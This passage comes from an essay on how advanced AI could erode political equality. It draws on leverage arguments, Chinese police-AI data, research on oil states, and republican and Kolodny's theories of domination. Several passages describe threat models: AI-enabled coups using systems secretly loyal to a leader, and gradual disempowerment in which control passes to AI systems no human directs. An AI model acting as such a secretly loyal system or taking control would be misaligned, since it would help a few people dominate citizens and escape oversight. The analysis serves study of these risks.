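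Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes the same argument in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people who might work on the problem. Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon employs about 1.5 million, and somebody has to persuade all of them that the work is at least acceptable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that labour is valuable and nobody can take it from its owner. Even if a government locks up an engineer, it cannot confiscate her ability to do engineering.

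That is a bit too strong, since governments and slaveholders have forced people to work for most of history. Enslaved people did indispensable work and had no rights. The landlords on the Chilean estates also needed their workers, but still controlled their votes. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse together and survive the consequences, which is why unions, savings and secret ballots matter as well. A more modest version of the argument still holds, because workers whom nobody needs cannot threaten to strike, however well they organise.

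A ruler who replaced citizens with AI would still depend on other people. As the appeals court reasoned in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a military that uses a company's model depends on that company for the next version. Unless the ruler controlled the AI, much of the leverage that citizens lost would pass to the few people who did.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a ruler would lose 40 units of benefits if citizens stopped cooperating. A purely selfish ruler will concede up to 40 units to prevent this. If AI replaces nine tenths of the citizens' cooperation, the ruler would lose only 4 units if they refused, and so will concede at most 4. In general, the most the ruler will concede is *L*(1 − *r*), where *L* is the loss from a complete refusal without AI and *r* is the share of cooperation that AI replaces. This maximum can fall even if citizens keep the same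 votes as before.

This simple model leaves out how hard it is to organise a refusal. If the citizens have only an even chance of managing it, the threat is worth 20 units before AI arrives and 2 afterwards. The model also leaves out force. A ruler who could break a strike at a cost of 15 units would not concede more than 15, so AI that made policing cheaper would weaken citizens even if it replaced no workers. It also doesn't include the form the concessions take. A ruler may prefer to pay people rather than give them votes, because payments are easier to take back.

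AI could also make the ruler far richer. If the 100 units became 1,000, the ruler could easily give the citizens 50, more than they could ever have bargained for. But they could insist on only 4 of those units, and the other 46 would depend on the ruler's generosity. Hadshar thinks most people might live better than the richest do today, if those in power allowed it, and still have no political voice.

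Finally, real rulers are not purely selfish, and laws and customs limit what they can do. The main dispute is over how much these restraints would protect citizens who had no leverage over their rulers.

### Does anyone have to plan it?

Researchers who use the argument differ on whether anyone has to intend the outcome. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, is about small groups that deliberately use AI to seize power illegally, including in established democracies, where coups have almost never happened.

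Some past coups involved very few people. Hadshar's guide for 80,000 Hours mentions one in Dahomey, now Benin, that took 60 soldiers in 1967. A group that small can succeed only if the rest of the army stands aside, and it then needs officials and workers to run the country. Kapp failed because they refused to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could replace human supporters in both taking and keeping power. They worry most about AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to a leader instead of the law, and about a few people having sole access to systems much more capable than everyone else's.

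Hadshar's own account is broader. She defines extreme power concentration as a situation in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. This could happen through a seizure of power, or because AI makes a few people or companies so rich that they can easily influence existing institutions or bypass them. People could also lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, because somebody misleads them or because events move too fast. She expects these processes to reinforce one another.

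In her fictional scenario, AI companies provide most of the American government's tax revenue by 2032. The president wants to block a merger between the two largest, but he drops the idea when economic models built on one company's AI predict that blocking it would cause a collapse. Three years later, the companies' executives could seize control openly but no longer need to. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, she says elections would continue in such a world, with candidates acceptable to the companies competing to offer the best state handouts.

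Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to a faster rival, and a government that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that doesn't. Each decision to replace people can be sensible on its own. Politicians might still win elections while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law says. Eventually, control could pass to AI systems that no human directs.

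At that extreme, citizens would be equal only as people are in a country where nobody can vote. Hadshar's scenarios threaten political equality more directly because they leave some people in charge of the rest, although she accepts that many scenarios would combine the two. The gradual version would also be harder to notice, because nobody would be conspiring. One possible sign of it would be a fall in the share of national income that goes to workers. By Kulveit and colleagues' figures, that share has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, so by this measure the process had hardly begun when they wrote.

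### Police AI and protest in China

The best evidence that AI can weaken people's ability to refuse to cooperate comes from a study of Chinese local governments. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) draws on a global database of news reports for 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. It also identifies, among nearly three million government contracts, 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

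Local governments bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' AI purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

It is harder to find out whether the AI worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so the places with the most AI might also have the most protests, even if it prevents many of them. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether unrest breaks out but not how much AI the police have already bought. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, some prefectures happened to have weather that made local unrest more likely. The researchers compared how much such weather increased unrest in prefectures with more police AI and in those with less.

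An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the results only reflect well-run prefectures having both more technology and less unrest. The estimate of a quarter is not very precise, and it is not statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the analysis.

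Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small example of a government needing fewer people to keep order.

The study by Beraja and colleagues supports the part of the argument about force, since AI seems to have made refusing to cooperate less effective without replacing the people who refused. But the study measures unrest rather than rights, and most of the people it covers had few political rights to lose. Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Whether rulers who need their citizens less then give them less of a say is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from research on oil.

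### Governments that live on oil

A government with enough oil can pay its bills without taxing its people much. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and have debated for decades whether oil makes them less democratic. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares these states to governments that would get most of their revenue from AI instead of workers, and predicts that such governments will lose their incentive to look after their citizens.

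The same paper is wrong to list Saudi Arabia and Oman alongside Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty, since the Saudi and Omani governments have spent heavily on their citizens. But Saudi citizens cannot vote for their national government, which matters more for political equality. They resemble the citizens in the richer version of the illustration, who receive 50 units but can insist on only 4.

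Oil might not be the reason, though, because many oil producers were autocracies before they found oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without substantial oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often as countries with it. When they counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the rate after 1980 was five times as high in the other countries.

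They explain the change by who got the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies, including the forerunners of Exxon and BP, kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept terms that were better for the state. Oil seems to have done little to protect autocrats until they could spend the proceeds.

A government that collected most of the profits from AI would resemble the oil states after the 1970s. If AI companies kept the profits instead, the government would still need to tax somebody, and the companies would be the ones with money and little need for citizens.

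*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines the reverse case, in 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in those decades anyway, so a better measure is the change relative to the general trend among the 36. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen about 9 points more than this trend, on a scale from 0 to 100. For countries that peaked after 1980, the figure was about 13 points.

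Government revenue fell by about 10% of national income in the decade after the peak, while protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive. If the argument from lost leverage is right, roughly this should happen when rulers start to need their taxpayers again. However, other events might have coincided with the peaks and contributed to these changes, and the countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

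Ross (2015) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) finds no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general, but it also finds substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Established democracies seem to cope better. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still among the most democratic countries. Guyana's discoveries are much more recent, and *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) concludes that they have not fundamentally transformed its politics.

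Oil income therefore seems to protect rulers who are already unaccountable more than it makes accountable rulers unaccountable. AI might have a larger effect because it could also replace clerks and soldiers, whereas oil income replaces only taxes. The closest parallel may be the Gulf monarchies, which have oil and hire much of their workforce from abroad. Their rulers don't depend on their own citizens for money or for much of the labour, and they can send home foreign workers who cause trouble.

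### Law and habit

Norway's experience suggests an objection to the whole argument: rights rest on law and habit as well as leverage. Retired people cannot strike, but nobody seriously proposes taking away their votes, and politicians in many democracies court them eagerly. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even as AI grows as a share of the economy.

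Some research on oil also supports the objection. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014. Oil appeared to harm democracy when they did not account for whether a country already had institutions that promote democracy, which suggests that differences in those institutions explain at least part of the apparent harm.

But laws need people to carry them out. A court can stop a government from cancelling an election only if officials and police obey the court. Law and habit helped to defeat Kapp because he needed the officials who held to them. If AI systems did officials' jobs, whether the systems followed the law would depend on their design. Designers could make them more law-abiding than any civil servant, or make them obey whoever was in charge.

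The case of the retired is also less reassuring than it looks, because retired people live among workers who are their children and who expect to retire themselves. If almost nobody worked, there would be no such group to stand up for everyone else.

Evidence from oil-producing countries suggests that an established democracy could probably remain democratic for a long time after its government stopped needing income tax. There is no comparable evidence about a democracy that no longer needs human officials and soldiers, because none has ever existed. Law and habit might preserve democracy there too, but without the officials and soldiers who have always enforced them.

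### Rivals at the top

Owners and officials could also check one another. 80,000 Hours points out that most powerful people today would lose if a single small group took control, so they have good reason to resist it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed some of this resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies, governments and culture can corrupt one another as easily as they can restrain one another. For example, tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence the law and public attitudes to smoking. Using one institution to restrain another can also just move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies heavily and pays every citizen an income. The companies have less power, but citizens now depend for their living on a government that no longer relies on them for revenue.

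Even rivals who restrain each other may protect only themselves. A king whose barons can resist him is less of a tyrant to the barons, but the peasants may see little difference. Rival elites have sometimes offered ordinary people rights in return for support, but they did so because those people had something they wanted, such as labour, votes or willingness to fight. People would still have votes to offer as long as elections decide who governs. Rivalry among elites can therefore help keep elections meaningful, but it would help citizens much less once elections no longer decided anything important.

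### If machines do only most of the work

AI may never replace people completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that technical progress will continue without interruption.

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its current level, she would expect power to become only moderately concentrated, as it has before in history.

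Expert forecasts of full automation vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated only by 2116. Progress since then makes 2116 look too late. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), which treats full automation as plausible but not yet here, cites an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can reliably do doubles every seven months. Still, governments and companies can be slow to hand over a job even when a machine could do it.

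Partial replacement might not weaken citizens. In the illustration, every tenth of their cooperation was worth the same to the ruler. If the last tenth were indispensable, for example because only people could repair the power grid, the ruler might still lose 40 units if citizens withdrew it. Wages for the remaining work could also rise. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the first part of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so workers might have more leverage than ever shortly before they lose it.

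Only the people who still had indispensable jobs would have that leverage. The grid engineers could demand political rights for everyone, or settle for better pay and a say for themselves. Other citizens would have to rely on the engineers' solidarity, and that dependence would already make them politically unequal.

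## Why do republicans hold that unchecked power destroys equality even when used kindly?

Republicans think that citizens whose ruler no longer needed them would be neither free nor his equals, even if he always treated them generously. Their tradition runs from ancient Rome through Renaissance Italy and seventeenth-century England to the American and French revolutions, and its leading theorist today is the philosopher Philip Pettit.

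### The slave of a kind master

Roman law distinguished the free person, or *liber*, from the slave, who had a master, or *dominus*. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit describes an image the Romans used to illustrate the difference. A slave has a gentle master who lets him do almost anything and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave nearly always gets his way, but only because his master lets him, so he is still a slave.

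Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, reaches the same conclusion starting from two rival accounts of freedom. Thomas Hobbes thought that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that, on this view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. He therefore compared a free choice to a set of doors that must all be open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if the doorkeeper leaves every door open and so interferes with nothing, where the person can go still depends on what the doorkeeper wants.

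If a prisoner can't free himself by changing what he wants, it would be odd if a slave could free himself by changing what his master wants. Flattery may get the slave a much better life, but Pettit argues that it does not free him, because he has to keep flattering his master.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives a more modern example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald may wish his wife Nora only good, and may even regret the power that law and custom give him over her, but he still has that power. Even if Nora were happy with him for fifty years, she would need his permission throughout.

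### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

*Domination and enforcement* starts from Pettit's 2012 definition, on which B dominates A in a choice to the extent that B has a power to interfere in it that A does not control. Interfering means removing one of A's options, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading A about it. Offering a reward doesn't count, because A can turn it down and keep the original options.

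The dominator can be a person or an organised body such as a company, but not a drought or a recession. Poverty and sexist customs count as domination only in a derived sense, because they leave some people at the mercy of others. A dominator must know about the power in order to have it, but someone can be subject to it without knowing. For example, a tenant who discovers years later that her landlord could have evicted her overnight was under his power all along.

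In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined domination in terms of "arbitrary" interference, meaning interference that is not forced to track the interests and ideas of the person affected. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, gives Pettit's two reasons for later replacing "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". First, people often call an action arbitrary when it breaks established rules, but a master can follow every rule of slavery and still have uncontrolled power over a slave. Second, "arbitrary" sounds like a moral criticism, and Pettit wants to be able to say who is free without first deciding whose conduct is justified.

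His example of controlled interference is a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If the drinker asks for the key the same evening and the friend refuses, the friend is interfering, but on the drinker's own terms. If the friend instead kept the key for a week because he thought it would do the drinker good, that would be domination, even if the decision was wise.

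Moen doubts that replacing "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" removes the moral judgement, because a government's interference counts as controlled if it serves interests that citizens could openly admit to while treating one another as equals, and people will disagree about which interests those are. Pettit went back to "arbitrary" in 2026, but as a plain description meaning roughly "unchecked". He warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference. A king who may imprison anyone he likes has an arbitrary power even if he only imprisons murderers.

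### Why freedom has to be equal

People's choices conflict, so nobody can be free of domination in all of them. Pettit therefore concentrates on the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society and that everyone can make at the same time. They include speaking one's mind, practising a religion, joining with others, moving house, owning things and changing jobs. They exclude driving on whichever side of the road one likes, because not everyone could do it at once, and addressing a meeting whenever one likes, because nobody would enjoy it if everybody did. In such cases, rules of the road or of debate can define a liberty that people can share.

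Citizens need enough protection in these choices to pass what Pettit calls the eyeball test. They should be able to look others in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that a power to interfere can inspire. Because the test depends on whether they have good reason, not on how they feel, a timid person passes even if she fears a neighbour who can do nothing to her, while a slave brave enough to stare down his master still fails.

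Pettit quotes Cicero's remark about liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". This makes sense if freedom is a status rather than a good that people can have in different amounts. In Rome, being a *liber* was the same as being a citizen, and a person who had more legal protection than a slave but less than his neighbours was not a citizen on the same footing. The protection a person needs also depends on how powerful other people are. Safeguards that work against an ordinary person are not much use against someone who controls the people providing them.

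Frank Lovett, another leading republican, prefers to talk about free choices. In his reply, *Freedom in the well ordered republic* (2025), Pettit argues for keeping the idea of free persons as well, because a republic should let citizens count equally, both with one another and in relation to their government. His theory of freedom is therefore also a theory of equality, but it doesn't require equal shares of everything. Some citizens may travel by private plane while others take the bus, provided that their wealth does not let them push the others around.

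### Guarding people from each other, and from the guard

Republicans look first to the law for protection against private domination by husbands, employers, companies or churches. Criminal law forbids some interference outright, and civil courts let people sue over much of the rest. Where one side is usually stronger, the law can give the weaker side powers such as a right to divorce or form a union. Pettit also wants the state to guarantee everyone an income, medical care, education and a lawyer when they need one. Someone who is hungry may have to accept a rich man's terms, even if they put her under his control.

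Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. If the law protects a worker against unfair dismissal, she doesn't need to study her employer's moods, or even to have read the law.

But a state strong enough to do all this could dominate everyone itself. In his 2026 paper, Pettit divides this danger into three powers, each with its own remedy. A state could stop its people from leaving, so they need a right to leave. It could single out individuals for bad treatment, so they need general and public laws, and judges who do not answer to the government. Even a state that treated everyone alike could impose whatever laws it pleased, so citizens need to choose its legislators and be able to contest its decisions through the courts, the press and public protest.

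Citizens must be able to contest decisions at any time. An election every four years does little for someone who objects to a decision made this month, or whose side always loses. Citizens also need information to contest a decision, so Pettit wants independent media and a statistics office that ministers cannot pressure.

Every law will disappoint somebody, so Pettit proposes a second test for the state. Suppose the government builds a prison next to a citizen's house. She has reason to think this was just tough luck if citizens share control of the government equally, but if it answers mainly to other people, she has reason to suspect that it put the prison there because she doesn't count. Unlike anarchists, Pettit does not think the state dominates people merely by existing, since nobody designed a world in which everyone has to live under one.

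### Is only the probability important?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the older view of freedom as the absence of interference, and they think republicans have misunderstood it. According to Carter, the older definition already implies the judgements that republicans give as reasons for a new one.

*The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) explains that a liberal measure of freedom counts possible as well as actual interference, but weights possible interference by how likely it would be if the person tried to act. The measure also counts combinations of actions. In an example of Kramer's that Moen discusses, Barry the bully lets Ernest eat an apple only after Ernest has grovelled. Ernest cannot both eat the apple and refuse to grovel, so he has lost some freedom by the liberal measure too.

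Suppose that a harsh master has a 50% chance of blocking any given choice his slave makes, and a kind master has a 0.1% chance. The gap is even larger for plans that need several choices to go through. If each decision is independent, a ten-step plan has about a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding under the harsh master and a 99% chance under the kind one. Calling both slaves simply unfree leaves out nearly everything either would care about from day to day. Still, the kind master's slave has only a 37% chance of making 1,000 choices without being blocked, so the liberal measure does capture some of his insecurity.

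Republicans can accept all of this. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) says the aim of protection is to make interference unlikely whatever the other person wants. That suggests splitting the risk into the chance that someone wants to interfere and the chance that they succeed if they do. The figures below are invented, and the third case is a citizen with a nasty neighbour and good police.

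| Who might interfere | Chance of wanting to | Chance of succeeding if they want to | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh master | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Kind master | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Hostile neighbour, under good laws | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The kind master's slave and the citizen face the same overall risk, so on a purely liberal measure this threat reduces their freedom equally. But the slave's safety depends on his master's character, while the citizen is safe despite her neighbour's. She can safely insult her neighbour, but if the slave insulted his master, his risk might soon rise above 0.1%.

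Carter and Kramer can reply that this last point is also about probability, because no real master is reliably kind. He may lose his temper, go bankrupt, or die and leave his slaves to a crueller son. They also think the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from gaining the power to oppress, so in practice the two sides often want the same institutions.

Republicans also have to rely on probability, as the third column of the table shows. They sometimes say that a person is free if nobody can interfere with impunity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), Carter asks whether attackers could stab people with impunity if the police caught 70% of them. Even if the police caught every attacker, the victims would still have been stabbed.

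Carter and Kramer may well be right about the word "freedom", but for political equality the third column matters more than the last. Someone whose safety depends on another person's good character has to care what he thinks of her, while he can ignore what she thinks of him. Making interference less likely improves her life but doesn't remove this imbalance.

### Could everyone gang up on you?

If goodwill doesn't count as protection, the republican argument may imply more than republicans can accept. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave plainly depends on those two staying kind. Simpson argues that the slave also depends on his masters' kindness when all three are kind. The only difference is that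 two of them would have to turn hostile instead of one.

Everyone lives among people who could overpower them by acting together. Simpson gives the example of a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", drawing water from a village well in India. He is strong and carries a knife, so no single villager could stop him, but a group of them could. Suppose that everyone in the village has sincerely given up the caste system. He now draws his water without fear, but only the villagers' beliefs have changed, and they could still stop him together. If a master's kindness cannot make a slave free, it is hard to see why the villagers' kindness should make the Dalit free.

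Simpson argues that the state cannot solve the problem of domination, because somebody has to be able to resist the state. Republicans give this job to the people as a whole. But a people strong enough to stop a government could also overpower any individual. Kolodny, who objects to inferior rank rather than domination, makes a similar argument. Nobody would be safe if everyone else in the world turned against them, so domination appears to be inescapable.

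Lovett and Pettit answer that people who could form a gang are not yet a gang. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park past many people's homes. Any two of the residents could successfully attack her if they acted together. But even two who wanted to could not act together unless each knew that the other wanted to and both could see a way to do it. In a decent society, it is also risky to ask a neighbour to help with an assault. So the two would-be muggers do not have the power to attack her, although they might acquire it.

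Lovett and Pettit contrast this with a Black customer entering a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white people tells him to leave, the others will back the demand. They already have this power without having to arrange anything, so they dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

In a 2026 paper, Pettit argues more generally that domination requires an agent that already exists and is able to interfere. The possibility that such an agent will come to exist is only a risk of domination, to be weighed by its probability like any other risk. He applies this to the people as a whole by comparing them to drivers, who together prevent collisions by following the rules of the road but don't thereby gain a means of joining forces to attack cyclists. Likewise, citizens who know how to vote out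 a government, or fill the streets when it cancels an election, don't thereby have a plan for persecuting one of their number.

Kolodny objects that the people would not need a plan to persecute someone, because they could stop restraining the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit replies that stopping together would also need a plan, and there isn't one. This is his least convincing answer, because a check can lapse without coordination if enough people stay at home. The people may not have dominated anyone in that case, but the state now can, so the distinction does not help the person it persecutes.

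The answer to Simpson works better, but it has problems too. The villagers around the well may need only one conversation to become a gang, so the Dalit's freedom would depend heavily on whether they have had it. Carter's encyclopedia entry describes the reply as rather ad hoc and notes that large groups may often have the knowledge and plans they need. *Domination and enforcement* argues that if well-meaning neighbours who haven't organised do not dominate anyone, then people in an ideal society without a state might not dominate one another either, in which case republicans lose one of their arguments for having a state.

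Sean Ingham and Lovett have since proposed a different test, under which a person is free if nobody would behave differently on learning that whoever has power over her is harmless. In a strongly patriarchal society, news that a husband never interferes with his wife might lead an employer to offer her a job. In San Francisco the same news would change nothing, because people there already expect husbands not to interfere, so the wife is free. Critics reply that this only means interference has become too unlikely to worry about, which is what Carter and Kramer had already argued.

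Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue, as older republicans believed. This seems right, and Pettit comes close to it when he says that laws fail unless people are brave enough to use them. But it matters how many people's virtue freedom depends on. A mob can form only if many people turn bad together and find one another, while a master has to change only his own mind. Republicans can therefore worry more about the master without having to show that the mob is impossible.

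### Who runs the republic?

The political theorist John McCormick accepts much of the republican case against domination but distrusts the institutions republicans usually favour. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), he argues that elections favour the rich and well known, and that modern republicans say too little about how to control officials between elections. Rome had tribunes, officials of the common people who could veto what the nobles did. McCormick proposes a modern version for the United States, with 51 ordinary citizens chosen by lot from outside the wealthiest tenth of households to serve for a single year. During their term, the tribunes could strike down one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision, and call one referendum.

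Nadia Urbinati, another theorist of democracy, objects that republican liberty does not by itself require an equal share in making the laws. In *Competing for Liberty* (2012), she argues that the Roman idea of liberty mainly meant security under law, and suited a republic in which the few governed. Elsewhere she criticises Pettit for wanting to transfer some decisions from elected politicians to supposedly impartial bodies.

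Pettit would have appointed experts set interest rates and run elections, because politicians have too much to gain from getting these things wrong. He thinks McCormick's distinction between aristocratic and popular republicans matters for designing institutions, but he doesn't see them as two radically different traditions. He can also point out that his standard requires citizens to share control of the state equally, so a republic where the rich always won elections would fail it.

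The objection still has force, because the right to contest a decision is worth most to people with money and time. Most citizens can't keep a lawsuit going for years, as a company can. Gilens and Page's results on American policy suggest that regular elections and independent courts can coexist with very unequal influence. If so, the usual republican remedies don't meet republican standards. McCormick's tribunes might help, though a body that may veto only one law a year would have to choose carefully which law to block.

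### Which concentrations of power the argument condemns

Republicans object to unchecked power, whether it is concentrated or spread among many people. Nearly 400,000 people owned slaves in the United States in 1860, and dividing power among that many owners did not make the enslaved free. Ten thousand minor tyrants can be as bad as one, and a single national police force constrained by law may be better than either.

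Republicans condemn a power to interfere in people's basic liberties when those people cannot control it. Ely called the system in Pullman, a company town, "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". A republican would agree simply because no resident could overrule the company, even if it had never acted cruelly.

Concentration makes unchecked power more likely because it removes the need to coordinate. If a hundred rival landlords wanted to silence a tenant, they would first have to discover that they shared this aim and then agree on what to do. A landlord who owned every house in town could act alone. The tenant would also have nowhere else in town to rent, and the ability to leave is often the only check people have on an employer or a supplier.

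Republicans can accept a good deal of concentrated power if there are checks on it. Courts, central banks, armies and large private fortunes can all be compatible with republican equality. But other people must be able to enforce the limits, and those subject to the power must have some control over the enforcers. A promise of good behaviour is therefore not a check, and neither is a rule that the powerful can repeal whenever it becomes inconvenient. If a single minister could overrule the Pullman company at will, the residents would be subject to the minister's unchecked power instead of the company's.

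Campaign spending is harder to classify. A billionaire who pays for campaign advertisements does not take any options away from the voters who see them, and if the advertisements are honest, he has not interfered with anyone in Pettit's sense. But he may gain far more say over the government than those voters have, and the government can interfere with them. That would violate Pettit's requirement that citizens share control over the state equally, though republicans would not object if he spent the same money on yachts. Pettit also accepts that there must be some limits on who controls the mass media.

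## Is the wrong in concentrated power a loss of freedom or a lower rank?

Republicans find it hard to say that a billionaire who pays for campaign advertisements dominates other citizens. Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified the complaint. In his book *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people object to having a master or despot mainly because it places them below another person. The billionaire can outrank other citizens even if he cannot interfere in anything they do.

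Kolodny argues for this partly by elimination. Philosophers usually explain political complaints by saying that somebody failed to improve a person's situation or invaded the person's body or property. Kolodny argues that these explanations do not fully account for some widely shared convictions, such as that corruption and discrimination are wrong. His main example is the conviction that a state must justify its power even to people it treats well. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy*, explains that Kolodny thinks this demand would remain even if the state never used force. The remaining complaint is that some people rule others, since the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

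In *The Pecking Order* (2024), a short piece about the book, Kolodny describes his case as cumulative, so a reader who doubts one example should look at the others. Sharp finds the argument about the state compelling but points out that Kolodny names no interest behind the claim not to be anyone's inferior, whereas a claim to have one's life improved rests on an obvious interest in living well. Somebody who doesn't already mind hierarchy could give up the convictions instead of accepting Kolodny's claim.

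### Three ways to rank below someone

A person can rank below someone else in three ways. They can be under that person's power, as a slave is under a master's. They can have less power than that person does over other people. They can also, for no good reason, receive less regard, meaning less respect, courtesy or willingness to serve their interests.

In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), a reply to critics, Kolodny illustrates lesser comparative power with hitchhikers. Suppose many drivers pick up white hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, none pick up Black ones. Refusing someone a lift does not seem to interfere with their choices, but white people can still get strangers to do something for them that Black people cannot. He illustrates lesser regard with a law that punishes assaults on white people more severely and with stronger condemnation,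 although both punishments deter equally well. The difference makes nobody safer, but the law treats white people as mattering more.

The idea of comparative power also applies to the billionaire, who has more power over politicians than other citizens do. Kolodny can therefore object directly to the billionaire's spending, whether or not it removes any of the voters' options.

Kolodny thinks a difference in power does not by itself create a hierarchy. In his example, Hyman has more power than Loman. Hyman subordinates Loman if he exercises that power or endorses it, for instance by welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate him. Loman can also subordinate himself by submitting, which includes fearing Hyman or being grateful for his restraint. Pettit interprets this to mean that Loman must be aware of Hyman's power, but Hyman could welcome his power privately without Loman ever finding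 out. Kolodny does think that Loman's belief in Hyman's power is enough for subordination, even if Hyman has no such power.

Kolodny holds that a person can be subordinate only to other human beings, partly because he considers it "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a company or a state, however much harm either could do. But the people who run a company can be someone's superiors. A person can also have many superiors at once, as in a caste system, where someone can rank below every member of a higher caste without having a master.

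Few people resent flight attendants for telling them to sit down. Kolodny explains this with what he calls tempering factors, which make a hierarchy less objectionable or not objectionable at all. The flight attendant's authority ends when the passengers leave the plane. A teacher's authority lasts longer but covers only certain matters. A hierarchy is also less objectionable if it arises from a chance encounter, if the weaker person can easily leave, or if the two people deal with each other as equals elsewhere. Slavery and caste are the extreme cases because they have none of these features.

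### How to hold office without being a superior

Government power has almost none of these features either. It is permanent and far-reaching, and people can hardly avoid living under some state. Kolodny therefore adds conditions under which officials could have power over citizens without being their superiors.

One condition, Impersonal Justification, requires that the officials' power serve reasons anyone would have, such as the public interest, better than a less unequal arrangement could. Another, Least Discretion, allows officials only as much freedom to decide as those reasons require. A tax inspector's power to let his friends off would violate it. Officials must also live under their own decisions and answer to citizens for them. Finally, citizens need equal influence over how officials use their power. Kolodny includes this condition because nobody can then say that another person's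 greater influence makes that person their superior.

Legislators have more influence over laws than voters do, but if the people as a whole control the legislature, Kolodny regards a citizen under its power as subordinate to the people rather than to the legislators. If the citizen also has as much influence as anyone else over what the people decide, then no individual is above her. According to Wilson's (2024) review of *The Pecking Order*, this control requires that the people be able to choose officials, overrule them, and give them directions that they follow. Voters can give these directions through elections if candidates run on clear platforms. Wilson worries that citizens might then be equals only at election time, since Kolodny does not require officials to obey them between elections.

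Sharp considers the blunter objection that a slave who chose his next master in a vote with a million other slaves would still be a slave. Sharp thinks Kolodny can answer this, because equal influence has to be combined with regular elections and limits on officials' discretion. It is less clear that voters control their representatives in any realistic democracy, where voters and representatives keep influencing each other. Sharp suggests that choosing some officials by lot, or rotating them, might also reduce hierarchy.

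### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Kolodny defines two people as having equal influence in a formal voting procedure if their votes have the same chance of deciding the outcome, assuming that every pattern of other people's votes is equally likely.

Suppose nine people vote in three districts of three, choosing between two parties. Each district elects one council member, and the party with the most seats governs. A voter decides the result in her district if the other two voters there choose different parties, which happens in half of the possible patterns. Her district decides who governs if the other two districts elect different parties, which also happens half the time. Every voter therefore has a one in four chance of casting the deciding vote, wherever the district boundaries run.

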